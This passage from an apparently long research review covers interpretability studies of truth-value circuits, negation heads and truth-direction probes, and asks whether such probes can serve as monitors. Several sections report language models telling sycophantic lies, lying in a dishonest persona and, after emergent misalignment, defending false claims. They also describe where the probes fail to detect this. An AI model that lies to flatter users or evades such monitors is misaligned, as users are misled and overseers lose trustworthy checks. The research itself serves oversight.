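The words "True" and "False" sometimes kept their influence into the late layers, especially on hard items. Among rules with the same number of hops, the ones a model got wrong more often also showed more of this late influence, with an average correlation of 0.45. Perhaps a model goes back to the facts when it hasn't used them successfully earlier, but the correlation doesn't show whether going back helps.

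Chen and colleagues also sorted attention heads into three roles. Splitting heads attend to commas, transmission heads gather information within one part of the prompt, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to "True" and "False". They assigned roles to 370 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads when the facts came first, far more than the 13 heads in Hong and colleagues' circuit. All three roles appeared in every model, but this is weak evidence because the method gives each selected head whichever label fits best.

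Removing heads is a better test, and the results differ between models. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, removing the 64 strongest fact-retrieval heads reduced the gap in probability between the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while removing 64 heads without a role increased it by 0.04. But the researchers had chosen the heads with roles partly because removing them does damage, so these heads would be expected to have a larger effect than heads without a role. In Llama, removing heads lowered accuracy to about the same level whatever their role. In Mistral, even the heads without a role were important.

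### The missing failures

Chen and colleagues analyze internal activity only on pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B did so on 75.4% of pairs, but Mistral-7B on only 35.1%. The restriction makes sense because nobody can measure how well a patch restores a right answer that the model never gave. But it means the four models' stages describe successful reasoning on different sets of items. Random guessing would get both prompts right in 25% of pairs, so many of Mistral's successes could be luck.

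Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answer needs to understand how the model fails. When it goes wrong, it may skip a stage, and reading its internal activity could then give a warning. Or it may go through every stage and make its mistake within one of them, in which case the stages would look normal. Chen and colleagues say that their results don't address how models fail, and Hong and colleagues measured the attention of Mistral's decision heads only on puzzles that the model got right.

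When the facts came first, Qwen3-14B correctly answered every item on De Morgan's laws but only 54% of those on contradictions, such as "A and not A", which is false whatever A is. The sequence of facts, expression and query does not explain why contradictions should be harder.

The step that turns "true or false" into "true" is also unexplained. Chen and colleagues found that MLP blocks contribute at each stage, but did not determine what these blocks compute. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the MLP blocks had little effect. The difference in tasks may explain this. Naming the letter A mostly requires attention to move information to the right place, while immediately answering "True" requires the model to combine the truth values.

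### Choosing the next step in a written deduction

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies models that write out a whole deduction, which is closer to how models reason in practice. The deduction follows a rigid format in which the model keeps a list of known facts. At each step, it picks one or two of them, names a rule, states what follows and adds the result to the list. For example, if U and C are on the list and rule 10 is "If U, C then V", the model can apply rule 10 and add V.

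Most of the tokens in such a deduction are easy to predict. The researchers looked for tokens that a model gave a probability below 0.8, and most of these involved choosing which fact to use, whether to add another fact, or which rule to apply. For each choice, they then built pairs of prompts with different correct answers. For example, replacing a rule's condition makes a different rule the right one. They found which attention heads read the altered text by patching heads at that text, and which heads use it by patching them just before the choice.

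In all four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4), the reading heads were mostly in earlier layers than the decision heads. Among the decision heads, those that match facts against the conditions of rules came before those that select a fact or a rule. A few heads had large effects. Restoring a single head in Llama raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points, and the largest effects in the Qwen models were above 12 points.

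The researchers then disabled the leading heads for all three choices, about 3% of the total, by setting their output to zero. The share of correct steps fell close to zero in all four models, from about 65% in Qwen3-8B and about 50% in Llama. Disabling a random 3% of heads did much less damage. With the leading heads disabled, the models still wrote in the required format, but the steps no longer made sense.

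Nguyen and colleagues also disabled these heads on two established reasoning benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProofWriter. Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6% and 29.2% respectively, about what guessing would give with two and three possible answers. The finding therefore transfers beyond the researchers' own puzzles, where they had found the heads. But the models solved both benchmarks in the same symbolic format, so the result doesn't show that the heads matter for reasoning in ordinary prose.

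The heads are also used outside deduction. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, disabling the heads for any one choice hurt performance about as much as disabling random heads, but disabling all of them together hurt it substantially more than disabling the same number of random heads. In Llama, several heads in layers 10 and 11 attend to facts, rules and the conditions of rules, so they may simply find relevant text.

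In this format, the model writes down which statements count as true, so it hardly needs an internal mark for truth. The written list makes its reasoning easy to follow, but any head that only reads the list processes a mistaken entry the same way as a correct one.

### Negation in GPT-2

To complete "Statement A and statement B are opposites. Statement A is true. Statement B is", a model has to reverse a truth value. The correct next word, "false", isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it. Saraipour and Zhang found that GPT-2 small solves this partly with its Negative Truth Heads, attention heads such as 9.7 and 10.7 that suppress "true".

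To produce "false", the model must do more than suppress "true". After head 10.7, "true" is among the tokens the output favours least, but "false" is not yet among those it favours most. The MLP block in the same layer then raises both words to the top of the ranking. The heads keep suppressing "true", so "false" can rank above it. A circuit of five heads and four MLP blocks preserved about 85% of the full model's preference for the right word.

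This is at best partial negation. When the prompt states that A is false, GPT-2 often outputs "false" again instead of "true". A mechanism that reversed truth values should work in both directions, so a general bias toward the word "false" may account for some of the success.

Saraipour and Zhang also tested the circuit on other pairs of opposites. It preserved the model's full preference for the right word with "correct" and "incorrect", but only a third of it with "positive" and "negative". Wang and colleagues had already found that head 10.7 suppresses names, so it doesn't specialise in truth. GPT-2 does better without this head when the right answer repeats the truth value in the prompt.

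Even within GPT-2 small, a different test of negation identifies different heads. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traces the model's sensitivity to "not" to layers 4 to 6, mainly heads 5.11 and 4.4, neither of which is a Negative Truth Head. Removing the heads identified in the study made the model less sensitive to negation on the study's own sentences but slightly more sensitive on a separate dataset.

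Larger models seem to rely on different components. Saraipour and Zhang found heads that suppress words in all four of the larger models they examined, but success on opposites depended on these heads only in Pythia 1.4B. MLP blocks were important for opposites in every model except Pythia 1.4B. The result for Llama-3.2-1B means little, because that model scored the wrong answer higher on average.

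### Similar operations in different heads

The accounts of Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Llama share a sequence of operations. Some attention heads find the relevant text, others bring information from it to the place where the model will answer, and later heads use that information to choose a word. Hong and colleagues put the question first and Chen and colleagues put it last, but the two descriptions are compatible because the studies tracked different things. Hong and colleagues followed the effect of the question through the rules and facts to the answer, while Chen and colleagues recorded how long the model still needs each part of the prompt and found that it needs the end longest.

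The specific heads differ between models. The circuit for the puzzle about C lies in layers 19 to 30 of Gemma-2-9B and layers 9 to 19 of Mistral-7B. In Mistral, head 14.26 belongs to two families, and head 15.8 moves information only when the question concerns the simpler rule. In Gemma-2-27B, several fact-processing heads affect the answer directly rather than through the decision heads. Hong and colleagues note that there is not yet a rigorous way to measure how similar two such circuits are.

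Gemma-2-27B also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or", and the researchers did not find an equivalent in the 9B model. The difference may come from the puzzles rather than model size, because they tested the smaller models only on "or" puzzles, which a model can solve without checking which word the rule contains.

Comparing heads across studies is even harder. Chen et al. and Nguyen et al. both examined Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but neither group reports whether the heads it found overlap with the other's. For now, anyone who wants to monitor a new model through its attention heads has to find the relevant heads from scratch.

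The task itself imposes much of the common sequence, which also weakens it as evidence for a common mechanism. No model can choose the right fact before it has read the facts. The order of the steps in between is less constrained, since the small transformer picks out true or false letters before it locates the rule. Gemma and Mistral both locate the rule first, which is therefore stronger evidence for a common mechanism, although two model families are a small sample.

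## Whether one representation of truth serves every subject

The logic-puzzle studies follow truth values through individual attention heads. Other research examines the residual stream as a whole, looking for a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate. If one direction worked for geography, arithmetic and tax law, people could train a probe on easy facts and apply it to statements that nobody has checked. Some directions work across many subjects, but ordinary changes, such as adding "not", can make them fail. Unless noted otherwise, "true" in these experiments means true of the world.

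### How "not" can reverse a probe

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reports the negation test that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed. On negated scientific facts, probes of this kind for LLaMA-30B did worse than guessing, with 37–41% accuracy. Adding the affirmative versions of these facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

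Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made a stronger case for truth directions, using simple, unambiguous statements and three sizes of Llama 2. In the two larger models, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. They also steered the 13-billion-parameter model with a direction computed from statements about cities and their negations. Adding this direction to the model's state for a false translation moved its "TRUE or FALSE" verdict 85% of the way to the verdict for a true one. Subtracting it for true translations moved the verdict 97% of the way in the other direction.

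So a direction found on one subject could control the model's verdict on another. But part of the effect may come from plausibility. A direction computed from likely and unlikely text, without any true or false statements, moved the verdict 70% and 54% of the way. Among the translations, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability the largest model assigned to the text.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the trouble with negation by using two directions. They approximate the model's state for a statement as

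$$a \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average state for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so only for affirmative sentences and points the other way for negated ones. Four sentences show the difference:

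| Sentence | True? | Position along $t_G$ | Position along $t_P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | +1 |

A probe that uses only $t_P$ ranks the true affirmative sentence above the false one, so its AUROC on affirmative sentences is 1. On negated sentences it ranks the false one higher, so its AUROC is 0.

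A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't separate the general direction from the polarity-sensitive one, because $\tau$ and $\tau p$ are equal whenever $p$ is 1, so it learns a mixture of the two. Suppose the general direction has length $g$, the polarity-sensitive direction has length $q$, the two are perpendicular, and the probe reads along their sum. Its score is then $\tau(g^2+q^2)$ for an affirmative sentence and $\tau(g^2-q^2)$ for a negated one, so it classifies negated sentences correctly if $g > q$ and backwards if $q > g$.

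In the table, the position along $t_P$ is positive exactly when the sentence mentions Paris together with France. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that some probes might detect this kind of close association between two terms instead of truth. The True heads in Vicuna-33B would also respond to it if they only detect matches.

Bürger and colleagues trained on both kinds of sentence to isolate $t_G$, which separated true from false statements in Llama-3-8B with an AUROC of 0.98. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models. A classifier based on $t_G$ was 94% accurate both on topics left out of training and on 104 replies from role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. An ordinary linear probe was 79% accurate on the same replies. They did not intervene on either direction, so these results support premise 1, that such a state exists,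 but not premise 2, that the model uses it.

### Nine tasks, probed at every layer

Bürger and colleagues read only the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer, on nine tasks that need progressively more work. They used four Llama and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. The results here are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

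| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Lyon is in France | Early to middle layers |
| One negated fact | Lyon is not in Peru | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Lyon is in France and Kyoto is in Japan | Early to middle layers |
| Counting among 2 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Lyon, Nice | Early to middle layers |
| Counting among 5 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Lyon, Oslo, Nice, Lima, Kyoto | Late layers |
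| Two counts among 6 cities | The same, with a second country to count | Late layers |
| One operation | 18 + 25 = 43 | Late layers |
| Two operations | (18 + 25) − 6 = 37 | Late layers |
| Three operations | (18 + 25) − (12 / 4) = 40 | Late layers |

The truth of a statement can be read from a model's internal state earlier when the statement is a recalled fact than when it is a computed result. The exception fits this pattern because a model can check two cities separately without counting anything.

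In layers 4 to 10, the probe trained on single facts was nearly perfect on new examples of the same task but had an AUROC near 0 on their negations. The two-direction equation accounts for this. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues therefore describe the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar pattern in Llama-2-13B, where the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers and the same in later ones.

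This explanation doesn't cover every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann probed LLaMA-30B at layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60, where the general direction should have prevailed if that model worked the same way. They used an older model, more complicated probes and less uniform statements, and any of these differences could explain the failure.

Probes failed in a different way on harder tasks. A probe trained on counting among two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counting among five, whereas a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82, so the information was present but the first probe couldn't detect it. Poulis and colleagues suggest that difficulty may also explain why *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found good transfer to logical variations of simple statements but weaker transfer to question-answering benchmarks.

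The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. At layer 25, probes trained on one operation transferred well to factual statements (0.96) but much worse to two operations, and worse still to three. Probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models themselves could tell right results from wrong ones. An 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to work out three operations before the end of the sentence, especially when the false results are off by at most 10. In that case it has no truth value to represent yet. Written reasoning usually gives each operation its own line, so a monitor's task would often be closer to the one-operation case.

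Instructions in the prompt can also change which probe directions work best. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers. But adding the question helped probes trained on two operations transfer to simple facts, raising previously weak performance to an average AUROC of 0.96.

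A truth probe trained on plain text can fail at some layers when applied to statements inside a chat template. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but did no better than guessing at layers 24 to 30. Anyone deploying a truth probe needs to validate it at the layer and in the format they will use.

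### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (true within a story) and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This suggests that the probes detect something broader than truth about the world, because the fictional statements include some about Frodo, who never existed, and the ethical items describe actions, which are right or wrong but not true or false. A representation of what people generally accept could produce the same result.

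Probes trained on the five kinds of truth were barely better than guessing at detecting lies told to please a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then repeated each question with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and had already picked an answer. They counted a response as a sycophantic lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's.

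A model that defers to a mathematician may not be lying. It may have revised its assessment, in which case an accurate probe would mark the new answer as true. Probes trained on the sycophancy examples almost perfectly separated the cases where the model deferred from those where it kept its answer, so its internal activity differs between the two. That difference could reflect deference instead of truth.

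Later training seems to have widened the gap. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which were trained only to predict text, probes trained on the other kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophancy. In the chat versions, they reached only 0.62 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest that the wider gap might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together.

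In a second set of lies, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies. On this set, a probe for truth about the world should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for what the user expects should have one near 1. The probes trained on the five kinds of truth again scored about 0.55, which fits neither prediction.

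Training one probe on all the sets together gave good results on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a shared truth direction that narrow training misses. "Truth" is probably the wrong word for what this probe detects. It has to rank "Paris is in France" above "Paris is in Spain" in a plain prompt and do the reverse after the instruction to be dishonest, so it can't be detecting truth about the world. It also can't be detecting what the user expects, because in the sycophancy set, agreeing with the user counts as the lie. The probe may have learned a combination of cues that fits all of these labels.

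### What it means for two directions to be similar

To predict when a probe would transfer, Ying and colleagues compared probe directions with a measure they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the model's states on the test data. Without $\Sigma$, this is ordinary cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Including $\Sigma$ gives little weight to directions in which the states hardly vary.

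Suppose the states have only two entries, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. If the first entry has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, the new measure gives (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or about 0.998. The probes would score almost every statement the same way, because the second entry, where their weights have opposite signs, barely changes.

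Across pairs of datasets, the new measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for ordinary similarity. The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks, because the measure is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data (the covariance of the scores divided by the product of their standard deviations). One of these probes was trained on the test dataset and predicts its labels almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also predict the labels well. Computing the measure requires a good probe for the new subject, which in turn requires labelled examples, so the measure cannot be used to predict whether a probe will fail on a subject without labels.

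The measure is still useful for judging earlier evidence. Several groups, including Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, have argued that models represent truth separately for each task because the directions are nearly perpendicular. But two probes can be almost perpendicular by ordinary similarity and still agree on most statements. The same caution applies to the change that Poulis and colleagues found after adding a question to the prompt. The direct tests of transfer by both Azizian and Poulis and their colleagues are better evidence.

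### One shared direction, or several joined together?

A joint probe can succeed on several subjects even if the model has no shared representation of truth. Suppose that truth changes the model's state along direction $u$ for statements about cities and along a perpendicular direction $v$ for statements about films. A probe trained only on cities learns $u$ and does no better than chance on films. A joint probe can learn $u + v$ and handle both subjects, but it would fail on a third subject whose direction is perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$.

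Suppose truth also changes the state along a direction $s$ shared by every subject. A probe trained only on cities learns a mixture of $s$ and $u$, and it can fail on films if $u$ is strong or behaves differently elsewhere. Training on both subjects together favours $s$ because $s$ helps with both, so the resulting probe should also have some success on the third subject.

The two accounts therefore make different predictions for a subject left out of the joint training. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples from the same datasets it was trained on, so its success is consistent with both accounts. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) also tested probes on a dataset left out of training. They studied whether a model's internal state distinguishes correct from incorrect answers to factual questions, and found this information concentrated in 2 to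 8 dimensions. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets and testing on one left out raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models.

This is good evidence that something is shared, at least among these question-answering datasets. In three small GPT-2 models, the same procedure raised the average AUROC by at most 0.05. The smallest models were also the ones without instruction tuning, so either size or training could explain the difference. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance (0.18–0.47) on HaluEval, a fifth dataset with a different format. However, a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99.

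Before concluding that a model has a shared representation of truth, researchers also need to know how accurate a probe could be from the wording alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this for Marks and Tegmark's datasets by training classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from each statement, without any of a language model's internal activity. These classifiers were 97–99% accurate on comparisons of numbers. Someone who sees only "ninety-one is larger than" can guess that the statement is probably true. A probe that succeeds on such comparisons after training on them therefore shows very little about the model.

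The wording learned from one dataset was useless on another. Classifiers trained on number comparisons were 49% accurate on Spanish translations, where the published probes reached 97%. Garg expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over wording that the probe achieves:

$$\frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.94$$

Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations were 96–99% accurate on negated statements about translations, while predictions based on wording were 50% accurate. This makes the transfer between subjects considerably more convincing, but the probes could still be detecting another property that coincides with truth on simple facts, such as being widely accepted.

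There is also evidence for local directions. Bürger and colleagues removed both of their directions from the model's states for statements about cities. A new probe could still separate the true statements from the false ones, but it failed on other topics. Ying and colleagues trained a joint probe, removed its direction from the states, and repeated this several times, training each new probe on what remained. The first five directions worked on every set. After removing the shared directions, they still found directions that worked well on one set and hardly at all on the others.

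So the states contain some information about truth that is shared across subjects and some that is specific to particular ones, which is what Ying and colleagues mean by a spectrum. This is fairly encouraging for monitoring, which needs only one direction that works across many subjects. But this finding doesn't show which of these directions the model uses.

Steering gives a first indication. Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions and paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then steered Llama-8B and measured the change in

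$$\log P(\text{right answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

Directions specific to one set raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The shared direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7%. Both effects were small and were largest where the model already strongly preferred the right answer, so steering did little to correct mistakes.

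Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The shared direction may be a sum of local directions, with only the local ones affecting the output. Or it may include a sycophancy-related part that is irrelevant to plain factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the shared one, which supports the second explanation.

Marks and Tegmark's much larger effects don't necessarily contradict this. They measured how a model labels a statement when the prompt asks for "TRUE" or "FALSE", whereas Ying and colleagues measured which answer it is more likely to give. A model could use a truth direction to label statements but hardly use it to recall answers. Cho and colleagues did change answers on TruthfulQA by steering. Qwen2-7B's error rate was 61% when they pushed hardest one way along their direction and 52% when they pushed hardest the other way, while random directions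 had almost no effect. But they had trained that direction on TruthfulQA, so the result doesn't show that a shared direction would do the same.

### Context and role-play

In a chain of reasoning, earlier statements should sometimes change how the model represents a later one, as in the syllogism about penguins. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of probe on four models with supporting, contradicting and irrelevant context. The models' states reflected relevant context, but irrelevant context also had a sizeable effect on where a sentence fell along the truth direction. A probe's reading of one line in a long solution may therefore depend partly on unrelated neighbouring lines.

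Schouten and colleagues also moved the state for a premise along the truth direction. This shifted the state for a related conclusion in the same direction, though the premise didn't fully determine the conclusion's state. The experiment bears more closely on reasoning than most steering experiments do, because it shows that how a model represents the truth of one statement can influence how it represents the truth of another.

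Role-play tests whether the direction follows what a model says or what it otherwise treats as true. Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures and used claims those people would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an aether. They set the average false statement to 0 on the probe's scale and the average true one to 1. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, Llama-3.3-70B played its characters convincingly, but the scores of their false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by these beliefs 14% of the time. Prompting the model to play a character also had little effect on the scores.

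This looks encouraging for anyone who wants a probe to work while a model plays a role, but it is hard to reconcile with the failure of Ying and colleagues' probes when the model had to play a dishonest person. Perhaps playing a character who sincerely believes in the aether affects the model differently from playing one who lies on purpose. The historical claims also don't cleanly test whether a probe scores false claims as false. After fine-tuning, their average score was 0.43, nearly halfway to true, probably because old scientific errors are more plausible than most falsehoods.

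A more intensive form of character training led Llama to defend 62% of its characters' false beliefs, but the beliefs' scores rose by only about 0.12. Emergent misalignment had a larger effect on the scores. It occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Scores for false claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false statements in a broader test. This training also turned the best truth direction considerably, to an ordinary cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original. The probe from before the training still registered a shift at least as large as a newly trained probe did, so the old probe remained useful in this case.

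## When two circuits count as the same mechanism

A truth direction describes a model's state at one point, whereas a circuit describes the parts that produce an answer. Whether a finding carries over to other tasks is an open question for both. Hong and colleagues, for instance, had no rigorous way to compare the circuits they found in Gemma and Mistral. Part of the difficulty is that "the circuit generalises" can mean three things:

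- The same components appear in both circuits. Head 14.18 of Vicuna-33B, for example, is in all three circuits that Ni and colleagues traced for yes/no questions.
- The same connections appear, so those components also read from one another in the same way.
- The model does the same computation in both cases, perhaps with different parts.

A component can appear in two circuits and behave differently in each. Makou and colleagues describe a study of the two-name task by Franco and colleagues (2026), in which the same head kept its general role across sentence templates but carried different internal signals. Two circuits can also contain different heads even though the model is doing the same thing, if those heads deliver the same information.

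Monitoring a model by reading a few known heads works in a new setting only if those heads perform the same function there. Which heads are involved doesn't matter if the only question is whether the model reasons consistently.

### Measuring overlap and faithfulness

The usual measure of structural similarity is Jaccard overlap, the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number of different parts they contain between them:

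$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one circuit has six edges, another has five, and they share three, there are eight different edges and the overlap is 3/8, or about 0.38. Identical circuits score 1. A difference in size limits the score, so a circuit of 50 edges that lies inside a circuit of 100 scores only 0.5. Two random sets that each contain 5% of a model's edges overlap by about 0.026, so values around 0.4 are far above chance.

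Circuit faithfulness compares behaviour instead of structure:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of performance, such as the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. $C$ is the model with only the circuit running normally, "full" is the ordinary model, and "empty" is the model with the activity in every connection replaced by activity from another prompt. If the full model scores 4, the empty one −1 and the circuit 3, the faithfulness is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A circuit that scores 5 has a faithfulness of 1.2, and one that scores −2 has a faithfulness of −0.2.

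The faithfulness ratio becomes unreliable when disabling everything hardly changes the score. If the full model scores 1, and 0.8 with everything disabled, a circuit that scores 1.3 has a faithfulness of 2.5, although its score is only 0.3 higher than the full model's.

Researchers test whether a circuit transfers by computing its faithfulness on a dataset that was not used to find it. They then compare the result with the faithfulness of the circuit found using that dataset.

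### Components that recur in unrelated tasks

Early evidence that circuits generalise came from shared components. Merullo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for the two-name task and a task about the colours of objects, and found that they shared 78% of their attention heads. They took this as a sign that the model reuses an algorithm. But some of the overlap might come from heads that the model needs for every task.

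Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this with six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used an attribution method to rank the heads and MLP blocks by importance for each example, and defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% in at least half of the examples. On average, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With a second attribution method, the difference was 5.4 points.

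The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The first method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Much of the overlap therefore probably consists of parts that the model needs for any task. This is why a figure like the 78% needs a comparison with an unrelated task, although the result doesn't refute that figure, which counts only heads.

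Addition was an exception. Disabling the components that only its circuit contained removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Of the six tasks, Boolean logic is the closest to the puzzles about truth values. Its circuit contained much the same components from one example to the next, but disabling them did little more harm than disabling a random set of the same size and type.

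After finding that the circuits of whole components were stable but not specific to a task, Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual neurons in the MLP blocks. These circuits were specific, since disabling a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than disabling another task's. But they were not stable, since typically only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered for at least half of the others.

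### Variants of a single task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked whether a circuit survives a change to the task it came from. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks: the two-name task, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt describes objects in labelled boxes, such as a ring in box K and a cup in box F, and the model has to name the object in a given box. This resembles finding the relevant premise in a logic puzzle.

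They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the complexity, the wording or the kind of thing mentioned. For each variant, they took the 5% of edges with the highest attribution scores as its circuit. They compared only variants that differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across the three models. A transfer failed if one variant's circuit was less faithful on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than chance variation in the test set could explain.

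| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest losses occurred in Qwen2.5-7B when the prompt listed eight objects in eight boxes. The circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth-box circuit. But the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, higher than the first-box circuit's 0.80. (The 0.80 is from the paper's full results. The main text gives 0.93.)

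Rai and colleagues suggest that transfer may be one-way because one mechanism includes the other, or because the two are distinct but partly overlap. Another possible explanation is that the method sometimes finds a poor circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for passive sentences had a faithfulness of only 0.52 on those sentences, while a circuit for active sentences scored 0.85 on the same passive sentences. The passive circuit had evidently missed connections that help with its own task, so its failures on other tasks are weak evidence of a separate mechanism.

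The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the best evidence that the model uses different mechanisms. Three of them come from replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X", which broke transfer in all three models. But some of these failures are small. In Llama, the circuit for sentences with three names scored 0.91 on sentences with an extra clause, compared with 0.98 for those sentences' own circuit. That counts as a failure, although the three-name circuit preserved most of the behaviour. The loss between the first and eighth boxes in Llama was clearer, at 0.39 one way and 0.18 the other.

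Structural overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer. Circuits from two halves of the same dataset overlapped by only 0.58.

### One faithful circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues also looked for a single circuit on datasets that combined two tasks in equal parts. The faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama were:

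| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits were almost useless on each other's task, but the combined circuit worked on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

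The combined circuit resembles a joint truth probe that adds a direction for cities to a separate direction for films. A circuit for judging statements could combine separate mechanisms in the same way. If the dataset contained both recalled facts and calculated results, a single circuit could score well on the whole set even if the model handled the two differently.

Such mixtures do not always form. With a cruder attribution method, two of nine combinations did not show the effect. In one of those two, the combined circuit worked on addition but had a faithfulness of only 0.08 on entity binding.

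As a remedy, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which edges matter for each one before looking for circuits. In their tests, this grouping completely separated examples of different tasks. It also largely separated the two variants in the seven pairs without transfer. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

### Many circuits for one copying task

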